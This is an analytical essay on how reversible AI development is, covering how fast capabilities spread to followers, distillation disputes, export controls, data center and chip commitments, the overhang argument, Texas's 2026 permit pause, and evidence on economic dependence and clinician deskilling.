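The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, came closer to measuring the spread of know-how by estimating how quickly the minimum computation needed to match a level of capability falls once somebody has reached it. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a separate trend to each level of capability. A weighted average of the trends gives a fall of about 60× a year, and the median gives 16×. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher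 than another released seven and a half months earlier and needed about a tenth of the training computation, although it wrote much longer answers and so cost more to run. Followers can progress faster than leaders because they know the goal is reachable and can train on the output of models that have reached it.

Some of the individual trends are absurd, with one implying a gain of 30,000× a year. MIRI's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×. A critic in the discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* called the method unreliable because its results vary so widely and depend heavily on choices that shouldn't matter much. The critic also thought it overestimates how fast followers catch up, partly because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to benchmarks. The critic and the author disagreed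 much less about the future. The critic expected the computation needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about thirteenfold in a year, and the author expected it to fall twentyfold.

In an opinion piece for Epoch AI, one of its researchers guesses that efficiency improves 10× a year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 50×, but also questions what these figures measure. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though the two have fairly similar designs. Better training data probably explains much of the gain. Some improvements also save more computation at larger scale. In one experiment, switching from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 26 at thirty times that size. If this is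 typical, a small developer gains less than a large one from the same idea, and the table overstates how fast small developers follow.

The fastest rates are also unlikely to last. If the computation needed fell 60-fold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would, after four years, need less than a tenth of the computation used to train AlphaFold, a specialized system for predicting protein structures. For planning over several years, a rate between threefold and twentyfold per year seems reasonable, though the evidence doesn't exclude rates outside that range.

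### The time a leader has to prepare defenses

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford any given capability, and the performance effect is that every developer can achieve more with the same budget. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread to everyone else.

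This gives the leader and its government a "critical period" in which to prepare before careless or malicious developers catch up. At a sixfold yearly gain, a follower with one-hundredth of the leader's computation reaches the same capability after 2.6 years, and one with a ten-thousandth after 5.1. But the period begins when a model first has the capability, possibly well before its developer discovers it through testing. Suppose discovery takes six months and hospitals then need two years to prepare. They would finish just before the first follower catches up at a sixfold gain, but about a year too late at a twentyfold gain. Plans for defenses that must be prepared in advance should therefore use the faster estimates.

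How much the leader can do with this time depends on the danger. A stronger model can find software flaws before attackers use weaker models to exploit them. In biology, Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Governments would then need other barriers, such as controls on laboratory equipment and screening of synthetic DNA orders. A leader's advantage also shrinks once further performance stops being useful, as happened in the early 2000s with programs that recognize handwritten digits.

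The leader loses all of this time if somebody publishes or steals the weights.

### Whether knowledge can be lost

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, although people most often cite them as proof that no technology can be. The argument depends on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so it can spread through documents and computer files. They haven't put tacit knowledge into words, and perhaps can't, so it passes mainly from person to person.

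The first atomic bomb required a great deal of tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that physicists expected the hard part to be producing plutonium and enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

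MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old one, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. A state that wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them rather than copy a design. It would still have the published physics and know that a bomb can work, so it would be slower than today's designers but better informed than those of 1943. The loss would take decades, because the people with the skills would first have to retire. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats this loss of skills as one part of a larger process in which a country also dismantles the materials and institutions that support its weapons.

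Much less of this applies to AI, because the weights of a finished model are explicit knowledge that a computer can copy exactly. Unlike a stored bomb design, a model would still be usable by anyone with the file and suitable hardware, even if everyone who trained it forgot how they did it.

Training a new frontier model is closer to the nuclear case. Pilz and colleagues call it a sophisticated engineering challenge, partly because engineers must divide the work among ever more chips without leaving many of them idle. If every leading developer stopped for twenty years, their successors would probably have to relearn some of this. But they would start with old code, surviving models and perhaps AI systems to help write the rest, and they could test many ideas on small models using little compute. Besides know-how, a country building a bomb needs fissile material, processing plants and a test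 site, which Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* includes among the prerequisites. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a large supply of chips. A long halt might therefore erode the ability to build better models, but it would not remove existing ones.

### Secrecy and training on rivals' outputs

Leading developers now disclose far less about how they train their models. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observed at the time that efficiency gains were spreading mainly through employees who switched companies, but gave no figure for how quickly this happens. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders, including regulators, to judge how far ahead a developer is.

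By 2026 developers were also hiding their models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, because rivals can train their own models on them. This training, called distillation, lets a rival benefit from a developer's methods without learning what they are.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax and reported that when Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation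 Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), which describes distillation as the core of these companies' development and claims that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only on June 9, so if the claim is true, Moonshot used it to train Kimi K3 within four months of its launch.

These accusations come from a competitor and a government, and at least one detail looks wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after both. They may have meant later versions of V3. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary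 industrial use, but that it can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. American companies may use distillation too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions a claim that the US company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to generate early training data.

Developers can slow distillation but probably can't stop it. Anthropic bans accounts it detects distilling its models, but says one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and that new accounts replaced banned ones. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. A ban doesn't recover answers a rival has already saved, so it mainly protects the next model.

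### Export controls as a brake

Limits on chip exports restrict who can use know-how at scale without changing who has it. If controls cut a follower's computation by a factor c, and training efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the controls delay the follower by ln c/ln g years. The delay is shorter when efficiency improves faster, so a tenfold cut delays a follower by 2.1 years at a threefold yearly gain, 15 months at sixfold and 9 months at twentyfold.

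In late 2026, the United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China and on Chinese companies' renting of chips in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases because it lost access to chips, and that Chinese models' lag behind the frontier could grow to nine months, from between three and six. Even if that forecast is right, the controls would not account for the whole increase. American developers were also making distillation harder and releasing stronger models, and a recent change to the index that Tom's Hardware uses to compare models put Chinese models slightly further behind.

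Distillation weakens export controls because it reduces the computation a follower needs. Anthropic argues that controls also limit distillation, since training on millions of collected answers also takes chips. Both effects are plausible, but neither Anthropic nor Reuters measures which effect is larger. Over a longer period, controls encourage Chinese companies to do without American chips. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, although Huawei's forthcoming chip can do only 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

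### Timescales for each channel

These ranges are rough judgments about how long a capable follower takes to catch up after the first public demonstration. Only the range for cheaper training comes from a calculation, which assumes that the follower has one-hundredth of the leader's computation and that training efficiency improves by 2× to 200× a year.

| Channel | Likely time | Uncertainty | What can slow it |
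|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that it can be done | Known the same day, imitated in months to a year | Large for imitation, since followers rarely rely on proof alone | Keeping the capability secret |
| Published methods | Weeks to months | Moderate; papers often omit details | Not publishing |
| Staff who change employers | Months to a year or more | Very large; mostly guesswork | Better pay, confidentiality, sharing details with fewer staff |
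| Outputs used for training | Days to start collecting, under four months to a new model | Large; based on disputed accusations | Account checks, hidden reasoning |
| Cheaper training | One to seven years | Very large; depends on the yearly gain | Limits on chips |

The faster channels mainly help large companies and governments, because imitating a frontier model within months takes money, chips and experienced staff. Unless someone releases the weights, individuals and small groups usually have to wait until training is cheap enough. Precautions against a rival developer or a hostile state should therefore be ready before the first demonstration or within months of it, while those against small groups can probably take a year or more to prepare.

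## Working out what data centers and chips commit us to

However quickly know-how spreads, nobody can train a frontier model without a large stock of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their plans for the whole year, as of late October, were:

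| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

The July total had been slightly higher. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, not because it wanted less.

### Parts with different lives

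The money buys things that last for very different lengths of time, and contracts bind the companies to further payments.

| Part | How long it lasts | What the owner can do if AI work stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 2 to 6 years in Microsoft's accounts, often longer in use | Use them for other computing, sell them or switch them off |
| Buildings | 15 years in Microsoft's accounts until mid-2026, 25 since | Let them to other users |
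| Grid connections | As long as the lines and substations | Serve another large user on the same site |
| Power plants | Usually decades | Sell the electricity elsewhere, if a grid is within reach |
| Leases | 1 to 20 years at Microsoft | Keep paying, sublet or negotiate an exit |
| Purchase contracts | Mostly under a year at Microsoft | Take delivery or pay to cancel |

Microsoft's purchase commitments come due much sooner than its lease payments, according to its annual report for the year to June 30, 2026. The company had $194.1 billion in purchase commitments, mainly for data centers, with 87 percent due within a year, and $443.5 billion in future lease payments, with only 7 percent due within a year. Most of the lease total, $329.1 billion, was for leases that had not yet begun. These start between fiscal years 2027 and 2033, and some depend on contractual conditions, so Microsoft may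 never owe the whole sum. If it stopped ordering chips today, most of its purchase commitments would end within a year, but it could still be paying rent in the 2040s.

Microsoft's customers have made much shorter commitments than Microsoft has. Their contracts, worth $678 billion in commercial revenue, average about 2.3 years, while Microsoft's finance leases, which resemble buying on credit, have an average of 13 years left. If those customers don't renew, Microsoft will have strong reasons to find other uses for the buildings.

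Five companies, the four above and the cloud provider Oracle, have $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in purchase agreements, according to HeadTopics' *Tech Giants Face $3.2 Trillion Off-Balance-Sheet Debt for AI Data Centers*. Some of the purchases, such as content licenses, are unrelated to AI. These commitments are not debt, despite the article's title. In *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, Leung (2026) checked an earlier version of the total against company filings and found that it consisted entirely of future leases and purchases. The same companies' actual borrowings were about $430 billion. The contracts are still binding, though, and some of the leases run for as long as 30 years.

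Capital spending can fall without any change in what a company builds. In July 2026, Microsoft began to assume that its data centers last 25 years instead of 15. The Uptime Institute, a data center research body, found an average of 11.3 years in 2024, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the change would make more of its future leases count as operating leases, which stay out of capital spending. According to BTW Media, this lowered the company's reported spending for 2026 from about $190 billion to $175 billion, although its investment plans were the same. Tracking the commitment therefore requires following leases as well as capital spending.

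### The dispute over how fast chips lose value

A company spreads the cost of a chip over the chip's expected life. A $40,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over four years, or $5,000 a year over eight. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) uses this example to explain why investors argue about chip lives. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate these costs by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

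Companies have both raised and lowered their estimates of how long servers last. In January 2025, Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which reduced that year's costs by $2.92 billion (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). In the same month, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because technology was developing faster.

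The chips seem to last longer than either assumption. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google and Microsoft retired older AI chips from their cloud services seven to nine years after launch, and not because the chips had stopped working. Those ages run from launch, so a chip bought two years after launch served two years less. On one research cluster, operators had to replace 0.36 percent of one generation of Nvidia chips a year and 0.82 percent of the next, though that came to only six chips. Zeoli also finds that a chip earns most of its money early, which supports part of Burry's case.

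Some of the most optimistic figures come from people with a stake in them. *Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company's chips can last eight years or more. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that an H100, an Nvidia chip launched in 2022, was worth more than it had been a year earlier because computing power remained scarce. A surge in supply or a fall in demand could reverse that increase.

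How long hardware physically lasts matters more for the timing of precautions than its book value. A chip that has lost 90 percent of its price can still do as many calculations as when it was new. The analysis firm Gartner forecasts that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030, according to InfoCom's *Η Gartner προειδοποιεί για χάσμα μεταξύ επενδύσεων και εσόδων στις υποδομές AI* (2026). Gartner calculates that owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by then to earn a 12 percent return, and expects them to bring in at most $3.6 trillion. Write-downs on that scale would ruin some owners and probably slow new construction, but would not shut down existing machines.

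### Why sunk does not mean irreversible

A sunk cost should not affect the decision whether to go on, because the money is lost either way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data center would cost $10 billion to build, last five years and cost $1 billion a year to run. Leaving out interest, a company should build it only if it expects revenue of more than $3 billion a year. Once the data center exists, the company should keep it running as long as revenue is above $1 billion a year. Revenue could therefore fall by two-thirds from $3 billion before the company had a reason to stop.

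The $1 billion threshold applies only if nobody else wants the chips. If another company would pay $500 million a year, after running costs, to use them, the owner's use has to bring in more than $1.5 billion to be worth continuing.

The owner could still switch the data center off immediately, but stopping has become more expensive. With $3 billion of expected revenue, the company expected only to break even, so canceling the project before construction would have cost it nothing. Closing the finished data center would cost it $2 billion a year in lost income. A government that wants less computing power could order a stop at either time, but it will therefore meet much less resistance before construction than after it.

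Debt adds to the resistance, because a company that borrowed to build has to make its payments whether or not the machines run. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in, compared with a surplus of $36 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which draws on the Financial Times. Shareholders can push companies to build less, but also to earn more from what they have already built. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth in core* reports that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day after its results, partly over doubts about whether the spending would pay off.

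Bankruptcy would not end the pressure either. Feeley points out that canals, railroads and long-distance fiber cables ruined many of their original investors and then served later owners for decades. Someone who bought the $10 billion data center for $1 billion would need far less revenue to make a profit than the company that built it.

### What remains after purchases stop

A halt in purchases takes time to reduce the stock of equipment. If spending has grown by a fraction g each year and equipment lasts L years, the share of the stock still running t years after purchases stop is

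(1 − (1 + g)^−(L − t)) / (1 − (1 + g)^−L)

If purchases grow 77 percent a year, somewhat below the latest figure, and hardware lasts five years, the newest year's purchases make up 46 percent of the stock. Three years after purchases stop, 72 percent of that stock is still running.

| Years after purchases stop | Spending grew 77% a year, five-year life | Spending was constant, five-year life | Spending grew 77% a year, eight-year life |
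|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | 87% | 60% | 98% |
| 3 | 72% | 40% | 95% |
| 4 | 46% | 20% | 91% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Fast growth makes the stock of chips young, so little of it wears out soon. The table measures the stock in dollars, but newer chips also do more calculations per dollar. If the price of computation halves every two years, chips bought in the most recent year provide 61 percent of the stock's computing power, and 85 percent of the stock's total computing power remains after three years.

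The eight-year column may be closer to what would happen in a real halt. Companies retire working chips mainly because better ones make them uncompetitive. If nobody could buy better ones, owners would have good reason to keep the old ones running. The stock of chips would also keep growing for some months after a decision to stop, unless buyers canceled their existing orders.

Climate economists do a similar calculation for power plants. "Committed emissions" are the carbon dioxide that existing plants will release if they run to the end of their normal lives and nobody builds another. The equivalent for AI would be committed computation. In the five-year example with fast growth, the existing equipment would still do about four times its current yearly computation before the last of it wore out.

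Power plants commit a country to decades of emissions because each plant lasts a long time, whereas the AI commitment comes mostly from how recently companies bought the equipment. If companies stopped buying chips, nearly all of today's would be gone within a decade. In both cases, "committed" describes what will happen if owners carry on as usual, and a government can close a plant or a data center early. But closing a coal plant leaves its past emissions in the air. Chips leave nothing comparable behind except the models already trained on them, and a model with public weights will outlast the chips it was trained on.

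### Whether a large stock of chips makes control easier

Building data centers may make AI easier to control later, because chips are physical objects that need electricity and cooling, and a few companies own the largest concentrations of them. Outsiders can already estimate some of the capacity. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Epoch AI estimated 618 megawatts at a large AI campus in Abilene, Texas, after Oracle told investors in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings were finished. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users to accept being cut off in a grid emergency. Legislators passed it to protect the power supply, but it shows that a state can demand a right to disconnect a data center as a condition of connecting it.

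An owner can also redirect chips to other work, such as weather forecasting or drug research, though hardware designed for one kind of model is harder to reuse. By contrast, nobody can count the copies of a published model or cut off their power.

These advantages have limits. Rajgopal had to piece together Meta's chip holdings from scattered public data, and he chose Meta partly because it had disclosed more than its rivals. An electricity meter shows how much power a building uses, but not whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. A grid operator has no control over a data center with its own power plant. An owner who gives up AI work may sell the chips abroad, which moves the computing power instead of reducing it. Governments could deal with several of these problems by requiring owners to register their chips and report large training runs, but they would have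 to do this before they needed the information. On balance, the existing stock of chips and data centers gives governments more control than released weights or spreading know-how do, provided they prepare to use it.

### The overhang argument

Opponents of a pause in AI training often argue that it would make later progress more dangerous. During the pause, they say, companies would keep buying chips and researchers would keep improving algorithms. When it ended, a developer could use the new chips and algorithms all at once and make a much larger leap than any it would have made without the pause. People call this unused potential an overhang.

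The size of the leap depends on whether the pause covers chip purchases as well as training runs. For a rough calculation, suppose a government bans training runs larger than today's for three years, while better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, which is at the low end of the published estimates. If chip purchases keep growing by 77 percent a year, the stock of chips grows 5.5-fold and efficiency 27-fold, so the first run after the ban could be about 150 times as large in effect as the last one before it. If purchases stop too, the stock shrinks to 72 percent of its original size and the leap is about 20-fold.

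One reply is that developers would have made the same 150-fold increase without a ban, in this example through three yearly steps of about 5.3-fold each. The ban doesn't make the total increase any larger, and it gives everyone else three years to prepare. The overhang argument therefore depends on the further claim that one large step is more dangerous than three smaller ones. That is plausible, because people can find problems in each intermediate model and correct them before the next, but it is less so if they would have ignored the problems anyway.

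Another reply is that algorithms would improve more slowly during a ban, because researchers learn partly from large training runs and some improvements bring their full benefit only at large scale. If algorithmic efficiency doubled each year instead of tripling, the leap would be 44-fold with continued chip purchases and about sixfold without them. Chips would also be busy serving customers during a ban on large runs, so a developer might have to divert them from paying work to start a huge run. A company that expected a decisive lead would probably do that.

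A government could also avoid the leap by lifting the ban in stages. Under a cap like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, each increase in the size of training runs would depend on what people had learned from the last. The overhang is therefore a good argument against a ban that doesn't limit chip purchases and ends all at once, but a much weaker one against a ban that limits purchases and ends gradually. No country has tried either kind of ban for long enough to test these calculations.

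### The Texas pause

Texas halted part of its data center construction for a time in 2026 because of concerns about electricity, water and local communities rather than the dangers of AI. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center that wanted to connect to the grid and to approve no connections until they had finished (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). On September 21, he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for these projects. This second order had no fixed end date (National Law Review 2026, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*).

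The environmental agency had trouble carrying out the order. Kern writes that, according to two advocacy groups, the agency sent out preliminary approvals for three gas-fired plants that would power data centers only days after receiving the order, although the governor's office insisted that no permits had gone through. The agency said it had suspended the permits in question. It then shut down its automated filing system and required paper forms, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

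The permit halt lasted eight weeks. Abbott lost his bid for reelection on November 3, and on November 16 the agency resumed normal reviews after hearing that ERCOT had finished collecting information about the effects on communities. The agency did not wait for the audit's findings, which ERCOT planned to report on December 10. The first permit after the halt appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. The restart applied to environmental permits, while Abbott had tied the pause on grid connections to the audit itself.

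It is hard to say how much construction the pause prevented. Requests to connect large users to the Texas grid came to 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, but the head of the state's utility commission expected much of that never to materialize. Developers had filed some requests in more than one place. Projects with their own power supply could go ahead without a grid connection. Kern cites a plant that the oil company Chevron is building for Microsoft. Existing data centers kept running, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings in Abilene came into use around November 1, in the middle of the pause.

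The pause affected projects while they were still cheap to stop, but a few months' delay matters little for a building that may stand for decades. A longer halt is possible, because the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to stop approvals again after she takes office on January 19, 2027, until the legislature passes stricter rules. SpaceX will have had its permit for about two months by then, and if it has started building, a new halt would come too late to stop that project cheaply.

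## Judging how dependent an economy has become

The Texas pause left existing data centers running, so it didn't test whether the hospitals, banks and offices that use them could manage without AI. A government that wanted to switch off such data centers would need to know this. People depend on AI, rather than merely use it, if stopping would leave them worse off than before they started.

Suppose 20 clerks in an insurance office used to process 1,000 claims a day. The office introduces AI, and 10 clerks now process 2,000. If the AI stops and each clerk works at the old speed, the office processes 500 claims a day. The fall from 2,000 to 1,000 is the loss of the AI's benefit. The further fall from 1,000 to 500 measures the office's dependence on AI, and the reversal time is the time the office needs to hire and train 10 more clerks.

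### How use turns into dependence

At first a firm adds AI to an existing process, and employees can still do the job the old way. Then it redesigns the process around the system, perhaps by accepting insurance claims only in a format the software can read. Employees get less practice at the old method, and new ones never learn it. The firm gives up the equipment, contracts and staff that the old method needed. Its rivals use AI to cut their prices, so it can't afford to stop using AI unless they do too.

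These changes can happen in any order, and each needs a different test.

| Change | Test | Sign of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| The firm rebuilds its process around AI | Switch the system off for a day | Work stops instead of slowing down |
| Workers lose the skill or never learn it | Have staff do a sample of the work unaided | Results are worse than before AI arrived |
| The firm dismantles the old alternative | Work through a month without the system | The backlog is still growing at the end |
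| Rivals' use makes abstaining costly | Estimate lost sales if the firm stops alone, and if all its rivals stop too | The loss is large only if it stops alone |

A firm can survive a one-day outage by postponing work. A month-long outage usually spans a payroll and a closing of the accounts, which can't wait. After a month of 20 working days, an office that can do 80 percent of its work by hand would be four days behind, and one that can do half would be ten days behind.

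If the fourth test shows that a firm loses a lot only when it stops alone, an industry-wide rule could let all the firms stop at once, though none could do so by itself. Tests like these would also help estimate the chance of being stuck, which Acemoglu and Lensman had to assume. Most published surveys instead measure how many firms use AI.

### What adoption surveys measure

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The early figures match the bureau's own summary, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

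Comparisons over a longer period are unreliable because the Census Bureau has changed the question twice. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that until November 2025 the question covered only the use of AI in producing goods or services. Since October 19, 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology, the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms that did not know whether they used the technology rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent in the first survey with the new wording, though nobody has shown that the wording caused the increase.

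Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms use AI. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Goldman Sachs found that 86 percent of the small firms it surveyed used AI, though all of them had taken part in its business training program (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). In late 2025, about 41 percent of American workers used generative AI for work, while only 18 percent of firms in the Census survey reported using AI, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

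None of these figures measures dependence. As the economist Nathan Goldschlag points out, one business may need AI to make what it sells while another has only automated its customer service, and both count as users. OpenAI's October 2025 figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users has the same weakness, since it includes people who ask one question a week.

The extent of firms' AI use suggests that most could still stop. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a more detailed Census survey from the winter of 2025–26. Of the 18 percent of firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, so only about 8 percent of all firms used it in four or more. Two-thirds of the firms that used AI did so to help people with tasks, and 2 percent reported cutting jobs. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average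 of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over three years. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 18 percent of the firms that used AI had fully integrated it into their core operations.

An economy can depend on AI in a few places that matter to everyone even when average use is low. If the firms that process card payments were the only ones that couldn't stop using AI, they would barely affect the national adoption rate. Large firms are also more likely to use AI, with about 41 percent of American firms with at least 250 employees using it by October 2026, compared with 23 percent of those with one to four, according to Willison.

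A US Chamber of Commerce survey comes closer to measuring dependence. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* reports that 75 percent of small firms using AI said limited access would hurt their profits. But any firm that benefits from AI should say that, even if it could go back to its old methods. The Chamber also has an interest in the result, because it lobbies against restrictions on business. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. Skipped hires don't appear in layoff figures, but they can also be a sign of dependence, because a firm that has doubled its work without adding staff has nobody to do the extra work by hand.

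### Whether people lose the skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centers introduced software that marks suspicious spots, but continued to do some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterward. The drop was six points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

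The study was not randomized, and critics have suggested other explanations for the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may instead have changed their habits. Allan Tucker adds that the endoscopy department went through major changes during the study. Budzyń and colleagues later described their work as "hypothesis-generating".

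A Norwegian trial tested whether doctors perform worse after AI is removed completely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters. The Polish study used a different measure.

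| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the beginning. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, so any loss of attention may fade once the software is gone. The Polish result would then show how doctors perform during an outage, and the Norwegian result how they perform after a hospital stops using AI. But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a drop from 28 to roughly 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one.

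A three-year Japanese study also found that doctors' unaided detection of adenomas did not decline. However, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the software as with it. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths. If so, the average detection rate would be a poor test of the skill that matters most.

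The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so the trial didn't test people who train with AI from their first day. Those people might never learn to work without it, and a hospital couldn't give them that skill by switching the software off. An earlier study cited by Pedersen and colleagues found that trainees needed about 325 examinations of men, or 539 of women, to reach an adequate detection rate.

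The deadline for preserving such a skill therefore depends partly on staff turnover. If 5 percent of the people who learned a job before AI leave each year, half will be gone in about 13 years. At 20 percent a year, that takes just over three. So call centers could run out of staff who can work without AI much sooner than hospitals, though they could probably also train new ones much faster.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI off and record performance with and without it separately. This would be a fairly cheap way to slow the loss, and would show a hospital how far it had gone. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one, so there is little basis for estimates in other occupations.

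### What happened when suppliers withdrew AI

Real withdrawals should be better evidence about reversal time than surveys, but the recent ones were easier for customers than doing without AI would be. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 at 19 days. The order covered Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, so customers could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, too little time for most firms to have rebuilt anything around it. The 19 days measure how long Anthropic and the government took to restore the model, not how long a customer could have managed without any AI model.

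OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, but brought it back for paying users within days because so many people complained. Some wanted the old model because they had grown attached to its manner. Better benchmark results may therefore not be enough to make users accept a replacement, and a company can fail to withdraw a product even when withdrawal is technically simple.

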